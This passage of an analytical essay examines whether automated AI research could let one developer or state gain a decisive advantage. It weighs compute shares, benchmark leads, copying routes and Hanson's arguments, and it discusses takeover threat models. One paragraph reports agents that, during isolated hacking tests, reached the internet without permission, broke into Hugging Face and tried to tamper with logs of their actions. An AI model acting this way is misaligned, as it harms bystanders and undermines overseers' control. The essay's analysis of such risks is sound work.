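This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The authors used an estimate of threefold growth per year, but they also list a tenfold estimate that covers all stages of development. If only this figure is changed to tenfold, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, and the feedback would already be strong enough. A lower estimate of 2.5 times a year raises the requirement to about 18%. OpenAI has greatly expanded its use of AI for research, so research inputs may also be growing faster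 than the authors assumed, which would raise the requirement further.

Two of the nine, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calculation "very loose" in a 2026 research note for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. They add that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper is better evidence for which quantities matter than for how close developers are to the threshold.

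### What developers report about themselves

Most of the evidence on present-day automation comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people there first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write whole files. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024.

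Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more research. Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gains at roughly four times for the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues find all these figures hard to interpret, but they think the upward trend is clear. They would prefer a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable AI than others.

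Anthropic itself also measured the share of its research and development that AI does with only high-level human supervision. It used its own models to make the ratings, which put the share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

The increase is steep, but AI doing 26% of the work speeds up research only modestly. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly, or to make people much faster at what they still do. A few more months of similar growth would therefore matter much more than the growth so far.

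OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In July 2026, the company said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But Chan and colleagues note that its newest model, GPT-6, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people complete in hours or days. Similarly, in developers' published test results, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. AI therefore contributes most where a program can check the result, which is also where a growth spurt is most likely.

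No developer publishes how it divides its research budget among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether more automation is making research faster or only more expensive.

### What researchers expect developers to do with such systems

A company's feedback loop could give it a lasting advantage only if its rivals couldn't use the same AI. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about this for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, and nine were academics.

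Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep for internal use any models that could do AI research, and a fifth expected developers to release them. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for those who expected developers to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use.) In 12 interviews, researchers gave as a reason for keeping models internal that a release would help competitors. In ten, they mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. One thought that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.

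Financial pressure was the most common reason to expect a release, and it also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. This revenue is part of a separate feedback loop, in which better AI brings in money that pays for more chips. A company could keep its best model to itself and still earn some of that money by selling a weaker version. Three interviewees doubted that secrecy would work for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries.

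The researchers disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Frontier staff see unpublished results, but they have commercial reasons for optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

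Field and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported. The interviews are a good source of reasons for and against keeping a model private, but they can't show how most AI researchers would answer today.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

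Software is only one part of AI development that AI could speed up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research behind better chips. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots produce more chips, along with the factories and raw materials needed to make them. Davidson et al. expect AI to automate the three in that order, with earlier loops continuing when later ones begin.

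The table shows what would follow if an explosion needed only the first loop, the first two or all three. The chances in the table are the authors' very rough estimates of how likely progress would be to accelerate after full automation, ignoring regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Loops needed | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
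| Software and chip technology | Many months to put new designs into production and make enough chips | About 75% | The same owners, along with chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Also mining, construction and energy companies, with larger roles for China and the Gulf states |

The loops most likely to accelerate progress are also the slowest and involve the most companies and countries. The estimate of 90% for all three rests on the argument that if robots can build robots, twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster than exponential. But no single laboratory owns the mines, power stations and factories this requires.

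The software loop fits Hanson's scenario best. It could happen inside one company, and Davidson and colleagues think a large enough explosion might leave power with a single country or even a single company. But they give the loop only an even chance of accelerating, and they think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, because training takes months and compute is limited. The company that got ahead would also start with a large stock of chips, so it would hardly be small on a global scale.

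A software lead might not last, either. Davidson and his co-authors find it fairly plausible that software will improve about a thousandfold and then slow down before the chip loops take over. Rivals could then catch up in software while the leader waited for new factories, and the advantage would pass to whoever could build factories fastest.

### A loop that every developer has

The value of r doesn't depend on who owns the AI. If r is above 1, it is above 1 for every developer that can automate its research, so the whole industry can speed up without any company pulling ahead of the others.

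The estimates of r describe whole fields, and a developer that cut itself off would lose most of the help it gets from the others. Suppose it does a tenth of the field's research and λ is 0.6. In the standard model, it keeps the same r but starts at a quarter of the field's pace. If the field's software had been doubling every six months, the developer's first doubling would take two years, while the others, still sharing with one another, would need less than six and a half months. The developer would fall behind even if its own progress were accelerating.

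The result would be different if only one developer had automated its research. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide work on AI software. The low end of Chan and his co-authors' range, 2 million automated researchers, would outnumber them several times over. The first developer to automate all of its research could meet Hanson's condition almost at once if everyone else still depended mainly on people and if labour could make up for a shortage of experiments. It would need enough chips to run that many automated researchers, and it would have to remain the only developer with automated research for long enough to use its advantage.

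If five developers with similar chips automated their research in the same month, each would have its own millions of automated researchers. Because p is above 1 whenever r is, a small lead could still grow, as long as the others didn't learn from the leader or pool their results. But the other four would have the same loop and, together, four times the leader's workforce.

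## Measure the leading developers against everyone else

The example gave five developers similar numbers of chips. Compute is less evenly divided among the five largest American developers, but none has a majority. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute each used in December 2025 for research, training and customers combined. It is measured in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

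| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Productivity needed to match the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 2.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 2.9 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 4.1 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 5.2 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 9.0 times |

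The last two columns are calculated from the central estimates. If research effort rises in proportion to compute, OpenAI has to make 2.5 times as much progress per chip as the other four to match their combined progress. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) estimates compute from power capacity, spending and press reports, with some guesswork.

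### Small in the world economy, large in AI

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares such spending with the world's total investment in AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. That $50 billion is therefore a little under 0.05% of world output, but OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

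Hanson's condition compares how well teams improve AI, so share of AI chips is a better measure of a team's size than share of the world economy. By that measure, the leader isn't small. OpenAI is partway through the revaluation Christiano described, in which AI research capacity becomes the resource that matters. Its share of AI chips is more than 200 times its compute budget's share of the world economy.

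A developer with 10% to 15% of the world's research effort has to be 6 to 9 times as productive as everyone else to match their combined output, while a team with a thousandth of the effort has to be 999 times as productive. For today's industry, the condition should therefore be roughly that a developer already doing a large part of the world's AI research becomes several times as good as everyone else at improving its AI, and stays that way while they try to catch up.

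That claim differs from the original and is much easier to believe, but Hanson could fairly reply that he never denied it. He doubted that a team could come from almost nowhere, and the size of today's leading developers suggests he was right to doubt it. That doesn't make an explosion inside one of them unlikely.

Size alone doesn't give one developer an automated workforce that the others lack. Chan and colleagues based their estimate of 20 million automated researchers on OpenAI's token output. If the other developers can generate as many tokens per chip, Anthropic could run about 14 million and SpaceXAI about 7 million. All three figures share the same tenfold uncertainty, and a developer that used every chip this way would have none left for customers or experiments.

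The rest of the world also has chips in reserve. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's share. If another company looked likely to pull far ahead in AI research, Google could move more of its chips to DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do the same, because Epoch AI reports that they get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's supply. Some companies that supply compute also compete with their customers. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another. A supplier that saw its customer pulling ahead would have a strong reason to want its chips back, even if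 the contract didn't allow it to take them.

A leader could still greatly increase its share of the world's AI compute without any research advantage, by buying more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch works through a case where they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch doesn't offer this as a forecast, and chip supply would probably slow them down first. But a developer with half of the world's research compute could match everyone else combined just by being as good as they are per chip.

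### How long a lead lasts

One way to measure a lead is by how long a model stays at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed there for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the top place from then to June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days.

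These figures understate how long a company stays ahead, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from 11 December 2025 until at least the end of June 2026. But Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and some of these increases are well within the margin of error.

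A more useful measure is how long the nearest rival took to reach the leader's level. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed that score 56 days later. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.9 in March 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed it after 84 days. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.3 in April, and Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points after 47 days. So OpenAI stayed ahead for half a year with a lead that never exceeded three months.

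Cunningham and colleagues estimated, very loosely, that each point on the index raises research productivity by about 9%. At that rate, OpenAI would need to lead all four of its large rivals by about 11 points to have a 2.5-fold advantage. In June 2026, it led Anthropic by 0.3 points. The true difference could be a few points in either direction, but an 11-point lead would be hard to miss.

If research became ten times as fast, a developer with a seven-week lead would be ahead by as much progress as takes 70 weeks today. Short leads are therefore reassuring only if other developers also become faster at copying the leader.

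### How far behind the cheaper followers are

An *open-weight model* is one whose internal numbers anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies build many of the best ones. They have far fewer chips than the American leaders, so how far they lag behind those leaders shows how well a developer can keep up with fewer resources.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network,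 which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same two models on a wider range of skills. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. These estimates differ partly because the tests differ and partly because every score has a margin of error, which leaves room for judgment about when a follower has caught up. For example, going by Epoch's central scores alone, GLM-5.2 was slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from seven months earlier. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the gap in the first half of 2026.

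That is a small gap for companies with so few resources. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing that year. DeepSeek V4 Pro got almost the same index score as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that training DeepSeek's model took about a seventh as much computation. A small developer can evidently stay within months of the leader with a fraction of the resources. Nobody has shown that such a developer can take the lead, and following takes fewer resources because others have already found out what works.

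### Whether anyone pulled ahead in 2026

AI's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply between March and August 2026. If one company's automation were compounding faster than everyone else's, its scores should have started to climb faster. Epoch's published scores allow a rough check of this up to June.

| | Best score, late November 2025 | Best score, mid-June 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.5 (GPT-5 Pro) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 10.8 |
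| Anthropic | 149.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 11.4 |
| Google | 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.6 |
| Chinese open-weight models | 146.1 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 152.7 (GLM-5.2) | 6.6 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both pulled away from Google and the open-weight models, at almost the same rate. This doesn't look like a local explosion, in which only one developer would do this, but it could be the start of a two-company race.

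Google then recovered. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another broad scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score and called them neck and neck.

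The evidence on whether open-weight models are catching up is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch measured it at three months and 7 points. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind, while the 2026 models were four to seven months behind.

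In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. But that headline was premature, because *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well below the newest American models at hacking.

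By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, although a recent change in the tests accounts for some of the difference. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the same Kimi model only 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, measuring each lag from the day a proprietary model first reached the same score. The two findings can both be right, because if the leaders have just made a big jump, a follower can be far below them in points and still match what they had three months earlier.

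There are signs that the leaders as a group extended their lead over the open-weight models during 2026, but hardly any that one leader pulled ahead of the others. Automated research is also not the most likely cause of the wider lead. Tom's Hardware attributes it to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and to new obstacles to copying.

### How rivals catch up

A leading developer can be ahead by no more than the time others take to copy its advances, so the fastest route by which an advance can spread matters most. Five routes are well known, and a leader can close some more easily than others.

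Publishing a method makes it available to everyone at once, which is how the whole industry got the transformer. A company can keep a method from spreading this way by not publishing it.

**Training on a rival's outputs**, or *distillation*, needs only ordinary access to the rival's model. A developer collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. According to Tom's Hardware, many people think that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, but several of the companies deny it. Anthropic has strengthened its defences, and American developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models write before answering, which is the most useful part to copy. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the American models refuse to give dangerous answers,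 since a rival can't learn from answers it never receives. A developer can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue from that model.

**Open release** gives others a working model to study, adapt and build on. It mostly helps developers further back, because open-weight models are already months behind the best closed ones. The leader can't control what its competitors release.

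**Staff moves** spread knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which ideas failed, and secrecy towards customers doesn't prevent this. Meta has spent more on this route than anyone else. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, about level with the best model of four months earlier. Meta also had plenty of chips, so the new staff don't fully explain that result.

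**Theft** could be the fastest of all. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the leader's AI the same day and could use it for research, but wouldn't get the staff, chips or experience needed to build the next version. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection, partly to prevent such theft. How common theft is is hard to judge, since victims may not notice it and have little reason to announce it.

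Rivals may also find the same thing for themselves, and it helps a lot to know that somebody has already succeeded.

### How reasoning training spread

OpenAI's o1 is a good test because it was a real advance and OpenAI tried to keep the details secret. Earlier chatbots mostly answered straight away, but OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length first. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and learns from the attempts that succeed. When OpenAI released the first versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, it described the general idea without explaining exactly how it had trained them.

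| Date | Days after o1-preview | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | 96 | OpenAI's full o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek's R1, with open weights |
| 19 February 2025 | 160 | xAI's Grok-3 mini |
| 24 February 2025 | 165 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 25 March 2025 | 194 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended o1's time at the top |
| 25 July 2025 | 316 | Alibaba's updated Qwen3, with open weights |
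| 6 November 2025 | 420 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with open weights |

Three other developers had reasoning models within about five and a half months, and Google had taken first place within six and a half. DeepSeek also published how it had trained R1, first alongside the model and later in *Nature*, so anyone who hadn't worked out the method could read about it.

Copying had become faster. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On that test, open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 followed o1-preview by four months, though it didn't fully catch up. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. By Epoch's scores, DeepSeek's V3.2 was still half a point short of o3 in December 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026,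 more than nine months after o3's release.

The general method therefore spread in a few months, while the ability to get the most out of it spread more slowly. This gives Hanson some support, since an advance of this size kept OpenAI in the lead for about half a year and didn't come close to letting it outdo everyone else combined. But o1 couldn't do AI research by itself. A future system that could do so would let its owner achieve far more with a six-month lead.

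### What public scores miss

Every lag above is measured from one public release to another. OpenAI announced o3 117 days before releasing it, and no model since GPT-4 has led the index for that long. If a leader uses a model internally for four months and its rivals release theirs immediately, its true lead is four months longer than the measured one. If everyone waits equally long, the error cancels out. Chan and colleagues warn that developers use their best research systems internally first, and that a lot of automation could happen without outsiders noticing.

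Anthropic, for example, held back its Claude Mythos Preview model. In April 2026, it announced that the model could find software flaws on its own and that selected partners had already been using it to do so. The effect soon appeared in public disclosures. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. CAISI tested the model, and its results are rare evidence of a hidden lead.

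| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 57.2% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Difficult security puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1% | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 92.9% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Advanced school mathematics | 99.5% | 100% | 98.6% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead at building attacks, but GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, matched or beat it at most other things. This hidden lead was narrow and probably brief. AISI called both models' hacking results some of the largest jumps it had seen, and cautioned that the four-to-seven-month lag it had reported doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

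By November, developers were also restricting some models to customers they had approved. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to security customers, and Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, so Anthropic's restriction, at least, doesn't keep a more intelligent model from its rivals.

Every model scores between 98% and 100% on CAISI's mathematics tests, so the results don't separate leaders from followers. GLM-5.2 almost matches the other models in mathematics and science but scores about half as high as they do on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs. Its developer, Z.ai, had claimed that the model's coding ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can prepare for well-known tests, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the lag. The lag also varies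 by skill, and in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* it is about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

Secret research methods are even harder to detect. Hanson's condition is about how fast a developer improves its AI, but a score measures only how good the AI already is. Suppose a developer found a way to double its research speed in January. Its next model might be only slightly better than expected, because most of the work on it was done before the speedup, and outsiders could easily attribute the difference to luck or extra chips. They would need several releases to notice the faster pace, and might not notice it at all if the developer also stopped releasing its best models.

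## Judge whether taking power depends on the condition

Hanson agrees that a local explosion would give society good reason to worry about AI. In his 2017 post he also argued that if such an explosion is unlikely, society has much less reason to work on AI risk now, because the arrangements that restrain powerful organisations should restrain AI as well.

### Why Hanson would wait

Most firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and Hanson counts them as smarter too. Their owners and managers lose a lot when control fails, so they usually keep them under control, and outsiders rarely need to know what goes on inside. People can sue an organisation that harms them, take their business elsewhere, shun it or elect politicians who will restrain it. Hanson admits that these methods sometimes fail, as with wars, revolutions, theft and lies. But no organisation has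 destroyed the world, and he sees no reason why the methods should stop working once organisations run on AI. A local explosion would be different, because the rest of the world might be unable to restrain a system more powerful than everyone else combined.

Hanson allowed for one other motive, the wish to keep all future generations, human or machine, under the control of the present one. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next. He thinks this would be very hard to prevent, and he isn't convinced that anyone should try.

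In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also argued that most of the effort on AI risk should wait until there are real systems that go wrong in ways people can study. People will know more about AI systems then, and they can spend whatever they save now. He thought human-level AI was at least a century off, and he compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to found a research field on nuclear war. He thought a hundred people working on the problem in the abstract would probably be enough, and perhaps even ten. He also worried that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

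In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson gave the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI for scheduling. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. But an AI that ran a whole firm or army could do a lot of damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson compared this to a coup, and said he had no more reason to fear somebody else's army falling to an AI than falling to human plotters. In 2023 he gave a chance of much less than 1% to a local explosion by an AI whose goals had changed without its owners noticing.

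Hanson's argument about timing now largely fails by his own standard. He told AI Impacts that people with long experience of AI research were the best judges of how close human-level AI was, and that he'd be very surprised if any of them with broad experience said it was almost there. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have worked in the field for decades. They write that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years.

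Real systems have also gone wrong. Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is the sort of concrete failure Hanson wanted to wait for, and it harmed a company that had no control over the agents. His remedy for harm to bystanders is liability backed by insurance, which works for damage that a company can pay for, but nobody could collect on the policy if the AI had taken over the courts.

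### Other ways to do great harm

The rest of Hanson's conclusion depends on whether a local explosion is the main danger. If AI could do comparable harm in some other way, a low chance of a local explosion would be much less reassuring. The table lists the main ways AI could do such harm and the lead each one needs.

| Route to harm | Lead required |
|---|---|
| A small team's AI outgrows the world through its own research | Hanson's condition |
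| One project stays far enough ahead during a slower explosion | A large share of all research, much of it kept private |
| A state wins through hacking or some other single weapon | A lead in that field, for long enough to use it |
| A small group takes over a government from inside | Control of the AI the government relies on, with no lead over other developers |
| A country or alliance outgrows the rest | More than half of world output, and little copying by others |
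| Change comes faster than institutions can handle | None |
| Many developers' systems escape control together | None |

### An advantage large enough to dominate

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a set of technological and other advantages large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that a project that finishes a fast takeoff before its rivals begin may gain such an advantage. It could then suppress its rivals and form a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Under his definition, the advantage could also come from better weapons, more money or control of a strong state, even if the holder isn't good at research. A holder might still not take power. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

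In 2019, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain this advantage even if AI only repeated the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He feared that an AI with the wrong goals inside the leading project would use it to seize the world, though he didn't expect a group of people to do so. A project that controlled its AI might use its lead more modestly, for example by helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

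His evidence is historical. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, where a player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes would keep beating planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technically advanced nations had also repeatedly beaten huge empires. He concluded that any great power with a thirty-year lead over everyone else could have taken over the world.

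These cases are better evidence about battles than about world domination. A navy that can sink every other fleet still can't govern a continent, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. More seriously, none of his great powers ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others. By his own account, any of them could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America in 1910 if the others hadn't stood in the way. This is close to what Hanson would predict, because the competitors restrained one another, although that did little to protect the people they colonised.

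He also makes an arithmetic slip. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and the front-runner's lead narrows to six months, which he equates to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. At the slow end, the leader would have five years of progress, a sixth of the thirty he thinks it needs.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument because a lead measured in months shrinks as everyone speeds up, unless the leader produces much of the progress itself. But *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* keeps a narrower version. He guessed, without a model, that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive strategic advantage. Such a company would need to be only 2.3 times as productive as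 the others to match all of them together, which is far less than Hanson's condition requires of a small team. However, 30% is about twice the share of the world's AI chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Christiano, whose views Kokotajlo had been arguing against, accepted much of this for countries. He thought a major power could well pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He doubted only that a smaller body such as a company could do it.

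### Winning in one field

A state may not need to lead in everything. Chan and colleagues warn that it could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, lists other possible weapons, including advanced drone swarms and new ways to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

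A small lead in hacking could matter because attacks are quick. Suppose one state's AI finds a serious flaw in widely used software ten days before any rival's AI does. If exploiting the flaw takes a skilled team a month per target, a ten-day lead makes little difference. If AI can attack thousands of targets in a day, the state could use those ten days to copy its rivals' models and shut down their data centres. It would then be far better than everyone else at improving its AI, but only because it had stopped them from improving theirs. In that case, meeting Hanson's condition would be a result of taking power, not the cause.

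Defenders have AI too. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace in largely digital fields, since both can move at the speed of AI. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. And an attacker who has shut down a rival's data centres still faces the rival's soldiers and any nuclear weapons the attack didn't reach. A lead in hacking alone would therefore probably not give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, unless it also let the attacker prevent retaliation.

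Chan and colleagues point out that a government has a reason to strike first, or threaten to, if it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. This belief could start a war even if the rival's lead is small or imaginary.

### Winning from inside a government

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by war. He usually assumes that the company's AI systems have already taken it over. Small groups have often gained control of large ones, so he thinks the size of the group matters less than Christiano supposed.

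Chan and colleagues describe two ways AI could help someone seize or consolidate power. People with privileged or secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, once AI does much of a state's work, anyone who wants to take or consolidate power will need fewer people to cooperate.

Hanson's comparison with ordinary coups is weakest on the need for cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups fail because enough of them refuse. If AI did nine tenths of that work, the plotters would need only the people who do the remaining tenth and whoever controls the AI's instructions. Firms and governments have been fairly safe to live with partly because they consist of people who can disobey, resign or talk to journalists. Hanson's 2022 post doesn't explain what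 would replace that check.

Competition between developers wouldn't prevent this kind of takeover, because the plotters' AI could be no better than anyone else's, or even somewhat worse, as long as it ran the ministries and the army. But the government would first have to hand much of its work over to AI, which gives legislators time to act. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another.

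### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking or subverting anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the possibility that advanced AI makes economic growth speed up as output rises, because output can then buy more AI and robot labour. It uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is a country's output, Y₀ its output at the start and k a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. This is the earlier growth law with p = 2, applied to whole economies.

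Suppose the world splits into two blocs that don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology. One has 60% of world output and starts out growing at 10% a year. Its share rises to 67% after five years and 86% after nine, and passes 98% just before the tenth. But a country with only 25% of world output can't outgrow the rest alone. If the countries producing the other 75% trade with each other and also start out growing at 10%, the lone country's share falls below 5% within nine years.

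The threshold is therefore more than half of world output. The United States produces about 25% today. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

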